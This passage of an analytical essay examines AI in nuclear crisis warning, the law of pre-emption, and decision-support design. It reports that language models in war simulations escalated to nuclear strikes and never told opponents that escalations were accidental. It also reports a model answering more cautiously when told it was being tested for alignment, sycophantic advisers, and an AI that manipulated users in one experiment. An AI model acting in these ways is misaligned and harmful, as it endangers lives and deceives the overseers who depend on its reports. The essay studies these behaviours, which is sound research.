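The same technology might make false alarms less common. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI could analyse data from warning sensors faster and more fully than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. A system that compared the satellite picture with the position of the sun and the clouds might have helped Stanislav Petrov in September 1983.

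Messmer also sees a risk of new false alarms. Neural networks can reach conclusions in ways people cannot easily follow, which makes a wrong conclusion hard to challenge in time. They also have very little data from nuclear crises to train on, and a model trained on other crises might misread a nuclear one. She mentions the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

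The shortage of data is more serious for some tasks than for others. Engineers have many recordings of test launches, ordinary flights and sunlight on clouds, so they can teach a model to tell a missile from a reflection and measure how often it fails. They have no comparable set of cases for telling a state that is planning a nuclear attack from one that fears being attacked. AI therefore seems more likely to help detect a missile in the air than to help judge whether an opponent intends to launch one.

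Interpreting troop movements falls between those two questions, and AI has reportedly already helped with it. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytical tools helped clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine activity for nuclear preparations. In the example above, such analysis would remove the false alarm before A disperses any bombers.

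The scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler go further, arguing that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders understand how a crisis looks to the other side and find more room for restraint. In the example, A's estimate jumped to 35% because A had not asked how a frightened B would behave. Considering that question lowered the estimate to 17%. An adviser that always raised the question, and was not itself afraid, would be valuable even without secret knowledge of B's plans.

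Leaders might not listen to an AI system's advice, and a system that tends to agree with its user might tell a fearful leader that the fear is justified. The advice also has to arrive in time. If both sides use AI to act faster, each may lose the extra minutes that better warning gave it.

In 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer suggests extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state. Under such an agreement, people would decide whether to launch, but they could still base that decision on a warning produced by AI.

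### When the law allows a state to strike first

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with a few exceptions. One is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and lawyers take this to mean that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others, including the British and American governments, hold that a state may also act against an imminent attack.

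The traditional test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A forecast of an attack next year fails this test, however high the probability it assigns.

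Some governments now use a broader test. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors that includes how soon an attack is likely to come, how probable it is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm. Under this test, probability alone can't determine whether a strike is justified. A 90% chance of an attack within three years leaves time for diplomacy, but a lower probability might justify a strike if missiles were about to launch and there would be no later chance to stop them.

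The requirement of imminence is much stricter than the threshold rule. If an attack would do a thousand times as much harm as preventing it would, a state following the threshold rule would act at a probability of 0.1%, and almost any hostile nuclear power would meet that threshold. The imminence requirement allows a state to strike first only when waiting has almost no value left. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and said it was defending itself against weapons that Iraq would later build. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

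None of the three systems described above produces evidence that could show an attack is imminent. A forecast of how many deaths to expect in a country next month does not identify an attacker, a target or a decision to attack. At most, a government could use such a forecast to decide where to look for better evidence.

A state that relies on an AI system and attacks by mistake can't avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces and officials do, and software has no legal standing to take the blame. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders may forget this and treat the machine as the one that decided, because some systems seem to reason like people. They distinguish AI that advises leaders from automated defences that could start a conflict without a further human decision, for example by responding to a cyberattack. With automated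 defences, the important human decision is the earlier one to switch the system on and let it respond.

It is less clear whether a reasonable mistake can excuse an attack. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which suggests that sincerely believing in a threat is not enough. In practice, states have sometimes been treated more leniently. In 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States later compensated the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

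If reasonable mistakes do count, a court would have to ask what a careful government would have done with the same forecast. The court would consider whether anyone had tested the system on comparable cases, whether officials knew how often it was wrong, and whether they looked for other evidence while there was still time. A government that acted only on a probability from an untested system would have a weak case.

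The spiral creates a harder problem for the law. By the last step, A can point to alerted crews and missiles on the road, which are the signs of an imminent attack that a court would expect. B can point to dispersed bombers and troops on its border. Each could argue in good faith that it had met the test, even though the evidence on both sides came from precautions against an attack that neither had planned.

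## Crisis simulations played by language models

The case for worrying about precaution spirals and synthetic foresight is mostly theoretical, but experiments in which language models play national leaders provide some data on how AI systems behave in a crisis. The results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from the rules and instructions researchers gave the models.

### The first experiments

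In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which one language model played all eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Five models each played every version ten times: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

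Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by scoring each action and adding up each nation's daily total. De-escalation scored −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear action 60. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall by the end. In the games that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5 took about 1.2 nuclear actions per game, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none.

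The score can mislead because it rises with the number of actions. In the same games, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without using any violence. Llama-2-Chat sometimes used violence and occasionally took nuclear action, but it averaged only 4.4 because it took fewer actions overall.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president in a fictional crisis involving Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in separate games, 80 for each set-up. Each game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Between the moves, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

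GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues also scored each team by subtracting its number of de-escalatory actions from its number of aggressive ones. Among teams that had been de-escalatory in the first move, 65% of the human teams became aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, since describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

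All these models are now long out of date, so the results say little about how current ones would behave.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Seven scenarios covered crises such as a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a threat to the regime. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

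On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and ten of them were nuclear. Payne measured escalation by giving each action a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models could not see.

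In 95% of games, play reached 450, the level of a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. In 76% it reached 850, a threat to destroy major cities. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release, uses the first figure for nuclear signalling. In the paper, both sides signalled in 95% of games, but tactical use was also 95%.)

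Payne's 95% is the share of games, not of decisions, that included a choice at 450 or above. That range appears to include threats at 850 that involve no nuclear strike. Payne lists 28 choices in this range that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear option, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 7% of choices.

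### How well the models forecast each other

Because a forecast was compulsory on every turn, Payne could compare about 650 forecasts with what the opponent did.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | about 190 | about 280 | about 180 |
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Within 50 points of the action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| At least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
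| Average bias | 6 points too high | 43 points too low | 55 points too high |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale is uneven. All the conventional options, from a diplomatic protest to total mobilisation, lie between 3 and 100, so a model that forecast large military exercises (40) when the opponent launched a full-scale assault (80) would be within 50 points. Payne also does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. Such rules have often been hard for conflict-forecasting models to beat.

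Most of the errors that decided games came near deadlines. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's pattern of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war.

### Did fear of a first strike drive the models?

One scenario tested pre-emption directly by telling each leader that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". In a game against Gemini, Claude instead opened by standing its forces down. Its briefing described the intelligence as having significant gaps, and Claude reasoned that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini then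 de-escalated too, though Claude later escalated gradually and won.

Fear of being struck first can lead a model to attack, but in this scenario the fear came from the instructions, which included the warning that hesitation meant destruction. Only a few games used this scenario, so it doesn't explain the nuclear use in the others. The models' stated reasons in those games more often concerned credibility, lost territory or a chance that might not come again, and several of these reasons also appeared in the scenario text.

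Deadlines seem to have mattered more, at least for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight and won six. In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory on turn 15 took everything, so a side behind on the last turn had no reason to wait. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

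The simulations also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more severe one and tell only that model that the change was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, though the instructions invited it to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which is the kind of misreading that drives the precaution spiral.

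### Games in which the models found a way out

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, describes a much smaller test. AI players led two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson report whether the crisis led to war or nuclear use, but they don't name the models or give a numerical measure of escalation.

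In the first version, the players set their own aims. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had already shown how much small changes can matter. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game without an initial crisis, using a small model, Mistral-7B, and kept the same 27 actions and scoring. They played ten games for each version.

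| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Lower randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare, at 0.08 per nation per game, and asking the models to consider de-escalation eliminated them. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

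The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. They tested one small model in the calmest scenario, and even with the best instruction the score rose during the game. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a country that did nothing while its neighbour invaded would have scored very well. Lower randomness makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is a good one. The experiment does show that users can steer a model away from escalation with a few words, and presumably they can steer it towards escalation just as easily.

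### Why the results conflict

The three most recent experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Payne | League and Dawson | Elbaum and Panter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Menu of 30 | Anything the player writes | Menu of 27 |
| Aims | Stakes set by the scenario | The players' own, except Red's in the third version | Set by each nation's description |
| Length | Up to 40 turns, or a deadline of 12 to 20 | Several turns | 14 days |
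| Number of games | 21 | A few per version | Ten per version |

The aim is the most obvious candidate, because League and Dawson saw nuclear use only after they changed it. Payne's scenarios included warnings of disaster if a leader backed down, and the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. A model could therefore launch an all-out nuclear attack and win before the other side retaliated. In a real war, the prospect of retaliation would be the main reason not to launch such an attack.

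The menu may also matter, since a list on which a third of the options are nuclear could make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. But Red and Blue used nuclear weapons without a menu, so escalation doesn't require one. Even combined with Payne's rules, a menu doesn't always lead to escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities in the same scenario, so the choice of model also makes a difference.

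Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Books and articles on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war. This is plausible, but training data alone can't explain why Red and Blue behaved differently after the instructions changed. League and Dawson propose to settle the question by running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only the type of move and who sets the aims.

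Wording can change the results even when the situation stays the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war, given analysts' forecasts of its success, cost and casualties. The average over 6,400 answers was 20.7. Adding one sentence that described this as a test of the models' alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3 and reduced every model's score. A model that looks cautious in a safety test might therefore be less cautious in use. The language of the question matters too, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which points out that all of Payne's games were in English.

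### From playing a leader to advising one

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it decide. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this advisory role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The escalation scenarios had five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and these were mostly threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

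These figures are far lower than Payne's partly because they are rates per answer, while his are per game. The two sides in his games made an average of about 31 decisions between them. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asked once could not tell that the next answer might differ.

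An adviser's explanations may also be a poor guide to how severe its choices are. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of American business students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Every model's choices became more severe between rounds, while its explanations mostly emphasised stability and cooperation.

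Games like these can expose faults in a model, such as unstable recommendations or a failure to consider accidents, before anyone relies on it. They can't show whether its advice would make a war more likely, because no person receives the advice and decides what to do with it. Lamparth and colleagues also had human experts play, but separately from the models. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept this but want to study people and AI deciding together, because they expect future decisions to be made that way.

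The Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise gave human players AI advice, and a newer experiment did the same with much lower stakes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants divided a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with an AI, another participant or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The experiment shows that people can like a model's advice without acting on it, but a choice about charity is a poor guide to a missile crisis, where leaders have less time and may depend on the system for facts they can't check.

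A leader's response may also depend on whether the model gives a recommendation or a forecast. Someone who would reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons might still believe a forecast that the other side will back down. In Payne's games, that was the forecast that failed most disastrously as deadlines approached.

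## Tools that can abstain, defer or show what is still unknown

When software answers every question with the same confidence, users cannot tell a good forecast from a guess. Designers have tried letting the model decline to answer, having it collect more evidence, showing a range instead of a single figure, and changing when and how people see its advice. Most experiments on these designs used volunteers making low-stakes choices on a screen, so the results may not apply in a hospital ward or a command centre.

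### Passing a case to a person

A model abstains when it gives no answer and defers when it passes the case to someone else. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens next. An organisation often falls back on a default procedure after abstention, whereas a human expert usually decides after deferral, and designers can estimate how often that expert is wrong.

The usual rule compares a confidence score with a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability that the model gives to any outcome. If a model puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 3%, its confidence is 97%, and if it puts the chance at 45%, its confidence is 55%. Designers choose the coverage, the share of cases the model should handle alone. For a coverage of 90%, they set the threshold at the score that 10% of a separate set of cases fall below, and the software sends any new case with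 a lower score to a person. A more elaborate version subtracts an estimate of the person's reliability from the model's confidence, so that people get the cases where they are likely to do better than the model.

The simple confidence score is a poor guide to pre-emptive decisions because it ignores how much harm each kind of error would do. If acting is worthwhile above a probability of 15%, a forecast of 15% is the most finely balanced case, but the model may not defer because its confidence that the event won't happen is 85%. A forecast of 50% goes to a person even though acting is clearly right. Deferring cases close to the action threshold would make more sense.

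In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays and found another problem. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The doctor therefore sees an unusual mix of cases, even though sending rare and dangerous ones to a doctor sounds sensible.

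To test whether this matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They may have expected a more even mix, since those who saw an uneven mix were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and nobody had told them what mix to expect, so a simple warning might help.

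Deferral can also discard useful information from the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which the model and the expert each have half of the information needed. To illustrate, suppose a model reads a blood test and a doctor examines the patient, and a complication follows only if exactly one result is abnormal. If all four combinations are equally common, either result alone gives the right answer half the time, so it makes no difference who decides. If the model instead requests the examination result from the doctor and combines it with the blood test, its prediction is always right.

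Abstention also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser showed only "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among the 115 people with the highest opinion of their own financial skill, those who had seen the adviser abstain switched to its recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had not. Among the others, the rate was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

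Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident users found it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that abstention gave them a rest. But the comparison group may instead have been irritated, because the advice they got in place of abstentions sometimes told them to drop a good choice for an equally good one. The software also abstained at random, although the instructions said it would advise when this was likely to help. Confident users therefore became more willing to follow a model that was no better at choosing when to advise. This did no harm because the advice was always sound, but a model with a bad abstention rule might gain the same trust.

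When a deadline is close, abstaining can have the same effect as deciding not to act. If the flood model in Bangladesh had given no forecast in July 2020, no money would have gone out, just as if it had forecast no flood.

### When the costs are missing

A model can make a confident forecast and still have no basis for recommending action, because the choice also depends on costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to account for this when choosing between acting and holding. If an unnecessary action costs a and a failure to act costs b, acting is better when the probability of the event is above a/(a + b). This is the action threshold C/L in another form, with a = C and b = L − C, because someone who holds and suffers the loss still saves the cost of acting.

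In one case, a student has failed every course so far and may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropout is above about 9%. The incomplete version replaces the figure of 100 with a remark that support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response is then to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

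Yamin and colleagues tested six models on cases from 20 datasets in subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. When asked for a short answer without any training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, only 11% to 43% of the time. Even when the models were given both costs, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs in the question also shifted that probability by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence was the same.

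After training, five of the models identified the missing information at least 93% of the time, and the sixth did so 85% of the time. But they still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the task between two trained models. The first checks whether the costs are given, and the second receives only the complete cases and chooses an action. This worked best for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of their cases handled correctly.

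The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and bigger ones may need less help. The test also measures whether a decision fits the model's own forecast, not whether the forecast is right. More fundamentally, the stated harm of an error can still be wrong, as when a police force leaves out the harm to people it searches needlessly.

### Deciding after each new piece of evidence

With sequential testing, the software tests the evidence again after each new piece. In the standard method, which the statistician Abraham Wald worked out during the Second World War, the software acts if the strength of the evidence reaches an upper limit, stands down if it falls to a lower limit, and collects more while it is between the two.

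Suppose a hospital ward has a 20% chance of an outbreak. Each day's test has a two-thirds chance of being suspicious if an outbreak is coming and a one-third chance if it is not. A suspicious result therefore doubles the odds of an outbreak, and a normal result halves them. The hospital will close the ward if the probability reaches 80% and stop testing if it falls to about 3%.

| Day | Result | Odds of an outbreak | Probability | Decision |
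|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 to 4 | 20% | Test |
| 1 | Suspicious | 1 to 2 | 33% | Test again |
| 2 | Suspicious | 1 to 1 | 50% | Test again |
| 3 | Normal | 1 to 2 | 33% | Test again |
| 4 | Suspicious | 1 to 1 | 50% | Test again |
| 5 | Suspicious | 2 to 1 | 67% | Test again |
| 6 | Suspicious | 4 to 1 | 80% | Close the ward |

Over many such episodes, this rule would catch 88% of outbreaks and close the ward in under 6% of the cases where no outbreak was coming. It would take about eight days on average to reach a decision. A hospital that always ran a fixed number of daily tests before deciding would need 18 tests to match both rates.

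The limits should lie on either side of the action threshold, and the distance between them should depend on the value of waiting. If each day's delay does a lot of harm, they should be close together. When waiting has no value left, they meet at the threshold and the hospital has to decide using the evidence it has. Mixed results can continue for much longer than eight days, so a real system needs a deadline.

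The method depends on each result being new evidence. Two reports from the same source would double the odds twice, when the second should have left them unchanged. The method could have reached its upper limit on the KGB's reports from London with no attack coming, because officers were sending in whatever signs Moscow had asked for. The same would happen if the software treated an opponent's alert as new evidence when its own side's precautions had caused it.

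### Advice to change nothing

Australia's Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and have an AI voice bot do the work. The staff union then reported that calls were increasing, and in August the bank reversed its decision. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models can predict the effects of such changes before anyone makes them.

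The study simulated call centres for 14 fictional banks, and ten models advised each bank twice. A model could recommend any mix of changes or none. It could also pay for more evidence first, including a short pilot at $15,000 per two weeks. At two of the banks, no available plan reliably beat making no change.

No model explicitly recommended keeping current operations, even at those two banks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest, because 75% of its plans changed nothing in practice, including three of its four for the two banks. But most of those plans were for banks where a change would have helped, so it did not distinguish the two situations either.

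This is limited evidence of a bias towards action. A change was worthwhile at 12 of the 14 banks, and every model was given a problem to solve, so recommending a change was usually right. The two banks where it wasn't are a small sample. Still, an adviser that never recommends leaving things alone will be wrong whenever no change is worthwhile.

The models' forecasts may partly explain this. On average they got the direction of each effect right, but they overstated the size of several. They predicted that offering callbacks would cut waiting by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but in the simulation it cut waiting by only 0.2 seconds. An exaggerated benefit makes a plan look better than no plan. However, the models' errors did not always favour action. They also predicted that using an AI voice agent would lead to about five times as many extra repeat calls as it did in the simulation.

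GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol bought about three items of evidence per run, while Claude Haiku 5.5 bought almost none and was less accurate about its own plans. The evidence may have improved accuracy, or stronger models may be better at both forecasting and choosing evidence.

### Ranges, sets and shaded words

A model that does give a forecast can still show how uncertain that forecast is. For a river's peak level, for example, it can give an 80% range, which should contain the true figure four times in five. If flood defences are 20 metres high, a range of 16 to 17 metres gives little reason to act, while a range of 18 to 22 metres is a reason to check the next forecast if there is time.

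When the possible outcomes are separate categories, the software can list the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least, say, 90%. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of going home within a week, a 32% chance of a longer stay and an 8% chance of needing intensive care. The list would leave out intensive care, which may be the outcome the ward most needs to prepare for.

A range can also be wrong. In RehearsalBench, the best forecasters' 80% ranges contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was often only 11% to 50%. Someone who sees a single narrow range cannot tell whether it reflects good evidence or overconfidence.

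Even a more detailed display of uncertainty may not make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

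People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty display. People who saw scores for each step checked less themselves, such as by searching the web or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which often understate the uncertainty of wrong answers, so better estimates might have helped more. But most people using such a display couldn't tell how good its estimates were.

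### Alerts that say where to look

An alert can recommend an action, or it can only flag that a decision matters and leave the person to work out what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, call these action signals and attention signals. They compared the two in games played by about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held official master titles. At critical moments, the software either showed the best move or only flagged the position as important.

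Action signals, which showed players the move, improved that move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment but also improved later play. Both types of signal were better than no help. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while novices gained less from them.

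The later mistakes may happen partly because a recommended move often belongs to a plan the player has not worked out. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best action assumes the best follow-up, which a person may not manage. A doctor could have the same problem after starting a treatment on a model's advice without knowing what should make them stop it.

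In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how advice from a biased model affects people's decisions. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and send either medical help or the police. Participants were to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Some saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence.

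The table shows how much the advice multiplied the odds that someone would call the police. A figure of 1 means no effect.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Others, biased model | 3.8 | 1.0 |

With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for Black men than for white men, and about 50% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With the biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant. But non-clinicians may have avoided the bias only because the flags had little effect on them, since even the unbiased flags' influence on them was not statistically significant. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the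 biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians stopped finding its advice reasonable.

An attention signal also has to be rare enough that people notice it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an evaluation of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Because attention signals take time to act on, a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead.

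### Asking for a judgement first

Software can also make people think before they see its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of this approach, called cognitive forcing, on 199 people. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply explaining its suggestions. On average, they helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others.

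People tend not to like these tools. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, prompting people to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load, but participants found a "what if" prompt more helpful. An organisation that chose between prompts by asking its staff could easily pick the less effective one.

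The prompts also take time. If recording a first judgement takes two minutes, the 585 flags in the example with a 1% base rate would take 19.5 hours, including 16.5 hours on false alarms. Staff under that pressure might type anything to get to the forecast.

People who commit to an answer first may still change it. Everyone in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment chose an option before seeing the AI's recommendation, but those with less confidence in their financial skill still switched to it about 70% of the time. Many of them had started with a poor option and were right to switch, but the AI also advised people who had chosen well to change to an equally good alternative.

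*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's preferred answer. It proposes building the software around the hypotheses a person is considering. This approach would suit a doctor who has a forecast for each possible treatment.

### Whether people will notice or care

A sceptic could argue that these tools are wasted effort because people ignore the uncertainty and follow the answer anyway. The best recent support for that view is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

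In one experiment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions without AI, but only 1% when an AI answer appeared automatically. Paying them ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised the second rate only to 7%. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. This is a strong form of automation bias, since people became both less accurate and less likely to admit that they did not know.

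People notice uncertainty when the AI expresses it clearly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated an AI's messages in a joint task. Hedged wording lowered their rating of the AI's confidence from about 85 to 58 out of 100 and made them think it less likely to be correct. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute found that warnings about a medical AI worked better when they stressed how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right.

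Simple warnings can also change what people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with an AI that tried to manipulate them. People who got no warning followed its steering 72% of the time. A short warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. A version that also required a written reply showed no detectable benefit over no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it gives designers a reason to try the less demanding version first.

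Other users have the opposite problem and ignore good advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions a large trial in which software suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely disregarded the suggestions. Displaying the uncertainty more prominently would hardly have persuaded them to follow the advice.

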